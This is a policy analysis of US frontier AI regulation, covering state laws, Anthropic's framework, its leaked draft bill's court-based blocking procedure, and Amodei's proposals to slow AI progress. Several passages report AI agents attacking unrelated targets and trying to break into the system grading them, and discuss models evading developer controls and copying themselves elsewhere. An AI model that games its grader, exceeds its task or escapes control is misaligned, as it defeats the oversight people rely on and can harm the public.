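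The penalties are small for the companies they target. At its August revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million in about eight minutes. The penalties also apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with a model above 10^26 FLOP and $400 million in revenue must report incidents and may not lie about catastrophic risks, but none of the acts sets a fine for it for breaking these rules.

### Whether a state can stop a model

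New York and Illinois come closest to a power to block models, through a registration rule. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement must identify the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and neither act explicitly allows officials to reject it because a model is dangerous. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

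A developer can also restrict itself through its safety framework. If it promises there not to release a model that fails a certain test, and releases the model anyway, it has broken the law. The attorney general can sue for a penalty, but none of the acts mentions a court order to withdraw the model. A developer that made no such promise can release the same model without breaking this rule.

All three acts leave remedies under other laws intact. An attorney general might therefore use a general statute, such as one against unlawful business practices, to ask a judge to halt a release because the developer had violated its own framework. This could work, but a judge might decide that legislators meant the fines to be the only remedy. The case would also depend on the developer having violated its framework rather than on the model's danger.

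### The release bans that two governors rejected

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have given the state much more power. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Developers also could not have used such a model internally, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction even if neither the developer nor an evaluator had acknowledged the danger.

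SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million, and some expensive fine-tuned versions of them. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely before they began training it and, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train such a model. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30% for later violations. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved new thresholds, but it couldn't have blocked a model.

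The bill also handled cyberattacks better than SB 53 does. It covered attacks on critical infrastructure when a model gave precise instructions for them, even if a human carried them out.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, and applied strict standards even to basic functions. He agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

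The first objection still holds up fairly well, since training has become so much more efficient. But it doesn't explain the veto by itself, because a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also has a 10^26 threshold and reserves most of its duties for companies with large revenues. The difference was that SB 53 required less. The second objection applies better to software that screens job applicants than to a model that can help make a pathogen, because the danger of such a model comes from its abilities and not from the industry that uses it.

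After the veto, Newsom convened an expert working group. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and SB 53 was an attempt to put those recommendations into law, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. An earlier version of SB 53 also required audits, but not until 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Instead of audits, the final law only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

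The version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) that the legislature passed prohibited deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or autonomous crimes. The attorney general could seek an injunction and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

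Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, only after legislators agreed to change it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They replaced most of the text with rules close to California's, removed the deployment ban and the injunctions, and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

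Hochul's objection to the term "unreasonable risk" had merit, because the bill left developers and courts to interpret it. But legislators could have defined the term or had an agency set standards while keeping the power to stop a release. Lobbying may also have played a part. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports that industry heavily influenced the negotiations and that New York dropped an audit requirement as a result. The bill the legislature passed contains no audit requirement, so legislators must have dropped any such requirement before the final vote.

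### Which of the framework's duties are new

Anthropic's proposal repeats much of state law, including the requirements to publish a safety framework and report on new models, and the ban on misleading statements. Some state rules are stricter. Anthropic would give developers 15 days to report incidents, while New York and Illinois allow three, and its proposal has no 24-hour rule for emergencies. The states also require a report on every new frontier model that outsiders can use, even if it isn't generally released. SB 53 would therefore have required a report on Mythos Preview if the model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the proposal's system-card rule would not have applied.

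The six-monthly risk report that Anthropic proposes is mostly new. State law already produces summaries of risk assessments, but these cover one model at a time or go to officials confidentially. The proposed report would be public and cover a company's models together. It would also have to cover automated AI research, which the state definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention, and cyberattacks that humans direct.

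Of the three states, only Illinois has outside review comparable to what Anthropic proposes. Illinois auditors will check whether a developer has substantially complied with the law's transparency rules and whether its internal controls work. The evaluators in Anthropic's proposal would test models and say whether they agreed with the developer about the level of risk. A developer that perfectly followed a weak safety framework could pass the Illinois audit and still get a very critical review from the evaluators. But Illinois gives its auditors better access than the proposal gives its evaluators, because the auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit.

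For security, the states mainly require developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights and to follow the practices they describe. Anthropic's proposal would require developers to protect the weights, with regular penetration tests, and its incident rules would cover stolen weights even if nobody was hurt.

Anthropic's proposal would also protect more whistleblowers than the state laws do. The California and Illinois acts protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of safety incidents, and New York's amended act has no whistleblower section. The proposal would cover all employees and contractors who report in good faith, so an engineer on an unrelated team could safely report a concealed test result.

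The largest addition Anthropic's proposal makes to the state requirements is the power to block a model, which no state has. The proposal would also let fines rise with global revenue instead of capping them at $3 million.

### When Anthropic would accept preemption

Anthropic says Congress should not override state laws unless it passes a federal regime that meets or exceeds the framework's strongest measures on catastrophic risk. Even then, Anthropic says federal law should displace state law only in the functions Congress takes over, such as testing covered models, licensing evaluators and closely related reporting. States would keep their authority over everything else, and courts would resolve any ambiguity in the states' favor.

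Following the federal rules also wouldn't protect a company from liability under state law. Suppose a hospital sued a developer for negligence after an AI-assisted attack. The developer could tell the jury that it had passed every federal test, but that wouldn't end the case or create a presumption in its favor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill that state senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would instead shield a developer from liability for critical harms it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Under that bill, the hospital would probably lose even if it could prove the developer was negligent.

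The framework makes the blocking power optional, so it's unclear whether a federal law without that power would meet the framework's "strongest measures", as Anthropic's condition requires. If it would, Congress could displace state safety laws without giving anyone the authority that Amodei demands in his essay. The condition also compares a federal law with the framework, not with existing state law, so a federal law with a 15-day deadline for incident reports could meet it while replacing the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois.

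Anthropic took this position on the same day as Amodei's essay, while President Trump was urging Congress to override state AI rules. Rozen (2026), in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, notes that Anthropic would need Trump's support to get its policies adopted in Washington.

### One national rule or several state laws

In an op-ed that DLA Piper quotes, Obernolte and Trahan argued for a national rule because companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all fifty, so safety shouldn't depend on where someone lives. State officials also mostly lack access to the classified knowledge about weapons that a federal agency could use. A single rule would also avoid the fifty sets of rules that the White House fears.

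California, New York and Illinois have so far mostly avoided that problem by copying each other's definitions and thresholds. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* predicts that a few early movers will create a de facto national standard. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, so a developer is unlikely to write a separate, worse safety framework for customers elsewhere.

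The three laws also provide a way to avoid duplicate work. California and New York can designate a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as their own, and a developer that follows it then satisfies the state's rule too. Illinois must do something similar for its whole act, but only for federal rules that include equivalent audits. Congress could therefore pass a strong law that spares companies much of the duplicate paperwork without overriding any of the three.

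Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) argues that the shared template suits the largest developers but still affects start-ups that build on their models. These effects are likely to be small, since the laws don't impose duties on a company merely for using someone else's frontier model in its product.

The strongest reason to let states act is that Congress often fails to. Even in his veto message, Newsom wrote that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress didn't act. States can also try things before Congress does, as Illinois is doing with audits. But so far they have mostly tried disclosure requirements. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a federal law should let agencies set and enforce safety standards. It praised the RAISE Act for prohibiting the release of models with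 unreasonable catastrophic risks. A month later, Hochul signed the act on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it.

The case for a single national rule is stronger for blocking models than for requiring disclosure. Developers can't easily keep a model out of one state, so if each state could block models, the most cautious attorney general might decide what the whole country could use. Federal preemption of state blocking powers would be reasonable once a federal authority had a working power of its own. Preempting the states before then would leave no one able to block a model.

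Some states are already preparing for more outside scrutiny. In July 2026, DLA Piper (2026) described Illinois's audit requirement as the only one in US AI law. It also noted that Virginia had enacted SB 384, which requires officials to study whether a system of independent verification organizations would work. California's registry of certified auditors may not open fully until a year after the Illinois audit duty begins, so the first Illinois audits will probably take place without it.

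New York's new office can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, without another vote by the legislature. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the state's definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can change it. The first recommendation is due by 1 January 2027. Four weeks before that deadline, Kaplan disclosed that most of the year's Claude models fell below the state's threshold.

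## The draft bill that leaked in October 2026

Anthropic's own bill text would override the main duties in all three state laws. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential copy and reported, citing three people with knowledge of the effort, that the company had been quietly pitching the text to congressional offices. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that a spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

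Within three days Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave a fuller explanation. He said federal policymakers had wanted to know what the framework would look like as a bill, so Anthropic drafted one and gave it to a few offices. The draft left out some things the company would like in law, he said, partly because its newest ideas weren't ready to be written into statute.

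The framework had left most choices about the blocking power to legislators. The draft makes those choices, and AI safety advocates disliked nearly all of them.

### The blocking procedure, step by step

The process starts with independent evaluators, who register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a developer and its frontier models. The developer may pay them as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. By itself, that rule stops a developer from offering a bonus for a favorable report, but not from hiring a more lenient evaluator the next time.

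An evaluator that finds an "imminent enumerated risk" must report it to Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment. If it discovers the danger in the first week of an eight-week assessment, the 72 hours don't start for another seven weeks. A conscientious evaluator would tell Commerce at once, but the rule lets a less conscientious one wait.

Commerce can't stop a model on its own. It has to petition a federal court in Washington and make a detailed case that the model is dangerous, separate from anything the evaluator has said (Shakeel Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). No other agency or official may suspend a model, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

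The court then decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It must also consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. If Commerce wins, the court can halt the model for 45 days (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*).

Under the "without deference" standard, Commerce would be in roughly the government's usual position when it sues for an injunction. The judge in such a case normally decides the facts from both sides' evidence and gives the government's account no extra weight. The FRONTIER Act would be much easier on officials, because a court could overturn the commerce secretary's final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge with no technical training might have to decide whether a disputed test of a model's knowledge of pathogens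 is reliable. The judge could find the evaluator persuasive but wouldn't have to give its view any particular weight.

The instruction to consider the harm a block would cause is more troubling. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft doesn't also tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. A sensible judge would probably consider it anyway, because judges usually weigh the hardships on both sides before issuing an injunction and Commerce has to prove the danger. But the developer's lawyers could argue that Congress left it out on purpose.

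The instruction could also defeat a petition that met every other test. If Commerce showed a 2% chance that a model would soon enable a cyberattack costing $10 billion, the expected loss would be $200 million. A 45-day halt of a model that brings in half of Anthropic's August revenue would cost the company about $4 billion in sales. A judge who compared only these two figures would leave the model on the market. The draft encourages this comparison, although it is crude, since many customers would switch to another model and the economy would lose much less than Anthropic did.

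It's less clear whether Commerce could go to court without an evaluator's support. Cimino says the aim is a petition "backed by an independent evaluator's assessment". If that assessment is required, the draft has the same gap as the limited-discretion version of the June framework, in which government testers can't act on a danger they find if the evaluator missed it. If Commerce can rely on its own evidence, the draft closes that gap, but Commerce would need people who can produce the evidence, and CAISI has few of them.

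### What "imminent" adds to the numbers

The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Both thresholds come from California law. The word "imminent" means the harm would also have to be expected soon.

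A petition has to meet both the harm threshold and the time limit. A cyberattack that is likely next week but would cost $400 million is too small to qualify. A model that could help an amateur make a pathogen and kill thousands is dangerous enough, but if the work takes a year, the developer can argue that the harm isn't imminent. Neither requirement specifies how likely the disaster has to be.

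Courts have sometimes read "imminent" broadly. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about contaminated land, the Supreme Court accepted that a danger can be imminent if the threat exists now, even if its effects come later. On that reading, the pathogen model would qualify as soon as people could use it. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", which leads to much the same result. In everyday speech, though, a harm is imminent only when it's about to happen. If a court applied that meaning, Commerce might have to wait until someone was close to finishing a weapon, when they would already have received most of the help they could get from the model.

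The everyday meaning of "imminent" works even worse for loss of control. A model that is about to evade its developer's controls may do so before a judge has read the petition, and an order addressed to the developer won't do much about a model that has already copied itself elsewhere. The useful time to act is when tests show that the model could escape and has some inclination to, which may be months before anyone could call the danger imminent.

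Critics also objected that the bill's thresholds were too high. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, calls this complaint valid and cites the July attack on Hugging Face as a real test case. That attack fell short even of California's reporting threshold. Cimino replied that Anthropic had taken the thresholds directly from existing state law, that they don't limit a company's liability, and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

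Anthropic's position has some merit, because blocking a product should require more than ordering a report about it does. But California uses these numbers to decide which risks a developer has to assess and disclose, so leaving out some serious incidents is tolerable there. Under a federal law that also bars states from acting, a dangerous model that falls below the numbers could stay on sale, and nobody could suspend it for that danger.

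### Compared with the June framework

| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | More than 10^25 FLOP, and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | A 10^25 FLOP line and a $500 million revenue test |
| Grounds for blocking | A significant risk of catastrophe, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | A foreseeable, imminent risk above California's casualty or damage figures |
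| Risks that can justify a block | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, a model evading its developer's controls |
| Who decides | An agency or a court, as legislators choose | A federal court, at Commerce's request |
| Evaluators | The agency could rate, license or assign them | They register with Commerce and certify themselves |
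| Who pays them | The developer, unless legislators set up a common fund | The developer may, if the fee doesn't depend on the results |
| State law | Displaced only in the functions that a strong federal law takes over | Displaced on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports; states can't suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

The biggest change is that the draft lets the government block a model only if the danger is "imminent". In the framework, an imminent danger was only a reason to move faster, and a significant risk that wasn't imminent could still lead to a block. The definition of catastrophic risk that Anthropic recommended in June required a risk to be "foreseeable and material" and didn't mention timing.

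The draft also drops the procedural grounds for blocking, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator without enough access. This gives developers a reason to obstruct their evaluators. Commerce will usually need evidence from inside the company to prove an imminent danger, so obstruction makes a successful petition less likely, and the developer doesn't risk a block for it.

The draft does not include automated research among the grounds for blocking a model, although Hashim says it handles the risks of automated research in some other way. A risk that mainly speeds up other risks is almost never imminent in the everyday sense, so it would have been hard to fit into the new test.

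The draft keeps much of the framework. The compute threshold and the revenue figure are the same, evaluators still review developers periodically, and developers can still pay them. The draft also requires a court order for every block, which was one of the safeguards Anthropic had offered legislators in June. The spokesperson was partly right that the draft represents the framework's proposals. But the framework let legislators choose between a strong and a weak version of the blocking power, and the draft takes the weak one. It also applies the imminence requirement to every block, which the framework had not proposed.

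### Where the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act

Hashim calls the draft much weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act, but he preferred its provisions on developers' security, containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. The last two matter because much of the danger could arise inside a company before it releases anything.

The draft's lower compute threshold is another advantage, because it should cover many of the 2026 Claude models that the FRONTIER Act's threshold would miss. That is odd for a bill supposedly written to protect Anthropic. The lower threshold also explains why David Sacks attacked the draft in October for covering too many companies, while safety advocates attacked it for doing too little to regulate them.

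Unlike the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft requires a judge to rule before any block, which protects better against political misuse and would be easier to defend on free-speech grounds. Mowshowitz takes the potential for abuse seriously, especially the abuse of threats, but he thinks a fast challenge after the block would be enough protection.

### The main criticisms and Anthropic's replies

Hashim's first complaint is that evaluators can certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act requires the government to license them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, predicts that auditors will compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic can't easily dismiss this concern, because it warned of evaluator shopping in its own framework.

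Cimino answers that a revised text would make clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. That could help a good deal, since most of the leading developers are in California, though the state's registry of auditors is still years from completion. It would also be strange for Congress to require the evaluations but let the states decide who is competent to do them. It would be simpler for Commerce to license the evaluators.

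On the burden of proof, Cimino said the power to stop a model is substantial and courts should apply a meaningful standard before anyone uses it. He accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used when it's needed". Mowshowitz replied that ordinary safety law weighs harms against benefits because most mistakes can be corrected, while a mistake with a frontier model might not be. He wants the government to take the model down first and argue afterwards. He added that the government's only source of information about the company may be an evaluator the developer picked, so Commerce would have to prove its case with that evaluator's evidence.

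He also points out that the government already takes models down first, as it did with Claude Fable 5 in June, but in an ad hoc way that damaged relations with allies. Cimino says the draft wouldn't replace export controls or other national security powers, while Stanciuc reports that no other agency could suspend a model. Both can be right only if the ban on other agencies is limited to catastrophic risk. In that case, the draft leaves the same loophole as the FRONTIER Act. A commerce secretary who thought a model was dangerous could either file a lawsuit, which would require a detailed case and face a skeptical judge, or send a confidential export-control letter like the one in June. Making the lawsuit harder would make the letter more attractive. Anthropic has more reason than anyone to want that loophole closed, since its own model was taken down that way.

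The draft never lets Commerce set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Since it also overrides state rules, only a new act of Congress could make the system stricter. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent auditing of AI companies, said that if Congress preempts many state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system that "can evolve in time". Hashim calls the rigidity indefensible for a company whose co-founder Jack Clark recently said that AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as next year.

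It also contradicts Anthropic's earlier position. When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, Anthropic wrote that regulators "should have the ability to update rules as needed". The company has legitimate reasons to be wary of giving officials this power, but Congress could limit the power without abolishing it, for example by requiring new standards to apply equally to all covered developers and survive court review. Cimino's general reply is that the draft was never meant to include everything, but this is less convincing because the draft also stops the states from filling the gaps.

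Most of the anger was about the draft's preemption of state law. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but states could still enforce laws on child safety and civil rights. Cimino says the draft also preserves whistleblower laws and state common law on liability, and favors the states where the text is ambiguous.

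The draft differs in that a further clause would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", thinks this would probably make it harder to get a court order restricting a frontier model. He seems to be right about the states, because the draft would stop their attorneys general from trying to block a model under general business law. Whether he is right overall depends on how often Commerce would win under the new procedure. The draft would add a federal lawsuit designed for restricting models, which existing law does not offer.

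Taking this power away from the states is reasonable only if the federal power works. Cimino conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said the draft includes preemption because some members of Congress are reluctant to pass an AI law that limits neither state nor federal regulation. The draft limits both, by restricting what states can do and making the federal power hard to use.

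Hashim and Mowshowitz both see the draft as self-protection. Hashim describes it as the work of a company targeted by a capricious executive branch, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against it than about the government failing to enforce them against everyone. The timing gives this some support, since Rijo dates the last edit to 29 September, four days after an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. But a fear of arbitrary officials doesn't have to be selfish, because every developer would face the same officials. That fear also doesn't explain the weaker parts of the draft very well. Self-certified evaluators mainly make the evaluations cheaper and easier to pass, and they do nothing to protect a company from a hostile administration.

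### The comparison with workplace-safety law

Cimino compared the court procedure to the way the government handles urgent occupational safety or chemical risks today. Section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets the secretary of labor ask a federal district court to stop workplace conditions that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm "immediately or before the imminence of such danger can be eliminated" through ordinary enforcement. An inspector who finds such a danger can warn the workers and recommend a lawsuit, but can't close the site. The comparison is accurate in that the labor secretary also needs a judge.

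The details of Section 13 are less favorable to Anthropic. The section sets no minimum number of casualties, so a trench that threatens to bury one worker is enough. It also treats a danger as urgent if the harm could occur before ordinary enforcement could remove the danger. Applying that test to AI would solve much of the problem with the pathogen model. If the government needed six months to make a developer fix its safeguards, and an amateur could finish a weapon in five, the court could act.

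The Section 13 procedure is also fast. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer, though the order lasts no more than five days. Mowshowitz argued that this workplace procedure is really his preferred approach, to block first and argue later, with a court's approval added. He overstates the similarity a little, because the judge can refuse. Still, an order that lasts a few days and rests on preliminary evidence is very different from one that a court grants only after deciding every question for itself.

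The two systems differ even more outside the emergency power. The Labor Department employs its own inspectors, writes and updates binding safety standards, and fines employers who break them, so it needs section 13 only when those tools are too slow. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have no power to set standards and would depend heavily on evaluators hired by the developers, so the emergency lawsuit would be its main tool rather than a last resort.

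Under Section 13, if the labor secretary arbitrarily fails to seek an order, workers who might get hurt can sue to make the secretary seek one. A similar provision for AI would help if an administration protected a friendly developer, though Congress would have to decide who could sue when the people at risk are the general public.

Congress has given mine inspectors more power. Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, an inspector who finds an imminent danger must immediately order everyone out of the affected area, and the operator can contest the order afterwards. The government acts before a hearing because a gas leak in a mine can kill dozens of people at once. A model that meets the draft's casualty threshold is more like the mine than the trench because it could also kill many people at once.

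Chemical law doesn't support Cimino's case any better. The Toxic Substances Control Act does have the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) go to court over an imminently hazardous chemical. But since 2016 the Act's definition of such a chemical has required officials and judges to assess the risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". Anthropic's draft would require the judge to consider the costs to the developer. A bill that actually followed these two statutes would keep the court's role and drop most of what critics dislike about the procedure.

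### Amodei's statement in December

Amodei responded to the criticism in a long post on X, answering a critic who doubted that Anthropic would support strong rules. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 published a full translation on 7 December in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). Amodei said that the company had made mistakes with the draft and that he was ultimately responsible for them. He said it shouldn't have made the text look like a complete bill, and that the language on federal preemption was too broad. He now wants federal law to serve mainly as a minimum that states can exceed.

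He also said he hadn't read the draft, explaining that it had never been a major effort to pass a law. Some congressional offices had asked for the framework in formal language, and he told his team to go ahead to show that Anthropic was serious. He said that if the company had been trying to get the bill passed, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington discussing it with members of Congress. In 2024 he had worked on SB 1047 many hours a day for several weeks and written much of Anthropic's letter of proposed amendments himself.

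This is believable but a weak defense. Congressional staff couldn't have known that the chief executive hadn't read the text his company was offering them, and they could easily have copied parts of it into a real bill. It also fits poorly with what Anthropic said in October, when the spokesperson told reporters that the bill contained policies Congress should act on. In December Amodei described the same text as not even a first draft, and not a starting point for negotiations over AI safety legislation as a whole.

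Amodei says Anthropic advocates the same positions in private as it does in its publications. The texts don't support this on the blocking power, where the draft would allow much less than the framework. Carelessness may explain the difference just as well as strategy, particularly if nobody senior compared the two documents closely.

He did defend the requirement to go to court, arguing that it could make the process tougher in practice even though it sounds lenient. In his view, an agency with unlimited power to block models doesn't have to follow a disciplined process and may approve more than it should, while one that has to justify itself to a judge tends to be more rigorous and stricter. He expects people to suspect a corporate motive and asks them not to reject the argument for that reason alone.

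The first half of the argument has some support. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX on its own authority after the first crash, but it waited for a second. The second half is doubtful. In 1989, after about ten years of work, the EPA banned most uses of asbestos. Two years later a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, largely because the agency hadn't shown that it had properly weighed the costs and considered less burdensome options. The EPA didn't ban another chemical use under that provision until 2019. That case concerned the review of a regulation, not a petition for an emergency order, but it shows how an agency facing a demanding court may either prepare its cases more carefully or stop bringing them. An understaffed office at Commerce, facing a developer with billions at stake and a judge who doesn't have to defer to it, seems more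 likely to stop bringing them.

No revised bill text is public. Cimino said in October that Anthropic planned to update the preemption language, but seven weeks later Amodei wasn't sure the company would draft legislative text again. He thought it might work better to give members of Congress a less formal framework for their own bills. Anthropic could then support those bills or seek changes to them, depending on how well they matched the framework.

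## From blocking single models to slowing the frontier

Anthropic's draft bill would let a court halt one model for 45 days. On 12 September, five weeks before the bill leaked, Amodei published an essay arguing for something broader, that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. On 30 November he set out five principles for a law that would require this. Under those principles, the government could stop a company from training a model, or from using a new one in its own research, even if no customer ever got access to it.

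### The September plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting a slowdown. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the July incident in which OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. They did little damage, but he feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

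The evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is better than the evidence for the botnet, which is only a forecast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has also said it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, as Constantin reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

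Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. Models then couldn't significantly deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

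His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished models.
- Companies and governments in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- The US and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, China above all, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. The US keeps its export controls in the meantime.

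Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. It couldn't take the second step alone. Competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law, so Amodei asked for a legal safe harbor, according to Parekh's newsletter roundup of that week in *AI* (2026). A law imposing the same limits on every company would mostly remove this problem, because the companies would no longer need an agreement.

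Amodei compared the embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervision works only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a fair criticism of a voluntary arrangement, and even the power to impose penalties may not be enough. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had identified some of its weaknesses but didn't make the bank fix them quickly enough. An evaluator who finds a hidden training run at an AI company needs to be able to report it to someone with the power and the will to act.

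### Five principles for a law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gave an early outline of legislation that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

A company would have to assess the risks every time it starts training a frontier model or starts using one internally, and it would have to disclose serious incidents publicly. In June, Anthropic had asked for a risk report every six months. An assessment at the start of training would be partly a forecast, because the model can't be tested yet. But Amodei wants it to cover security and monitoring as well as alignment, and a company can judge its security and monitoring before training starts.

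Under the testing and auditing principle, government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test frontier models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other key national security risks. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". Unlike the leaked draft, this principle has the government license the evaluators, and unlike both the draft and the FRONTIER Act, it doesn't require the danger to be imminent.

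Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for these decisions, to avoid arbitrary and secretive judgments. He has separately defended the draft's requirement of a court order, so it isn't clear whether he would let an agency act first. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). It supports the power anyway, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

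Every frontier company would have to give embedded evaluators the access that Anthropic volunteered in September. The June framework's evaluators would have had to ask about training logs, but embedded evaluators could read them and notice a problem that nobody had thought to ask about. They would judge whether each company's safety practices are adequate and work as described.

AI companies have used models for years to write data-filtering code and make chips run more efficiently, which Amodei considers unremarkable. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor with no human involvement or understanding. He thinks AI may be able to do this in the near future and that it would be dangerous for any company to try. To draw a line between the two, he suggests making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models.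 A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

Suppose a company finishes a much better model every 90 days. If it had to wait 90 days before using each model for research, the next one would already be finished, so its researchers would always work with AI that was one generation old. With a 14-day wait, they would have the newest model for 76 of every 90 days.

Amodei had considered two ways to slow progress across the industry: limiting the computing that companies use to improve capabilities, and setting capability thresholds. He now prefers the thresholds. The government would block the training or deployment of a model that crossed a threshold unless its developer had made matching improvements in safety and security, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. For example, a company might have to protect its weights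 against foreign intelligence services before it could train a model able to do a month of an engineer's work unsupervised.

Parekh says the testing and pacing principles together come close to "a license to train". That is accurate for models near a threshold, because their developers would have to satisfy the government before going ahead. This requirement is a large change from June, when Amodei asked only for power over deployment.

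### What a regulator would have to see and measure

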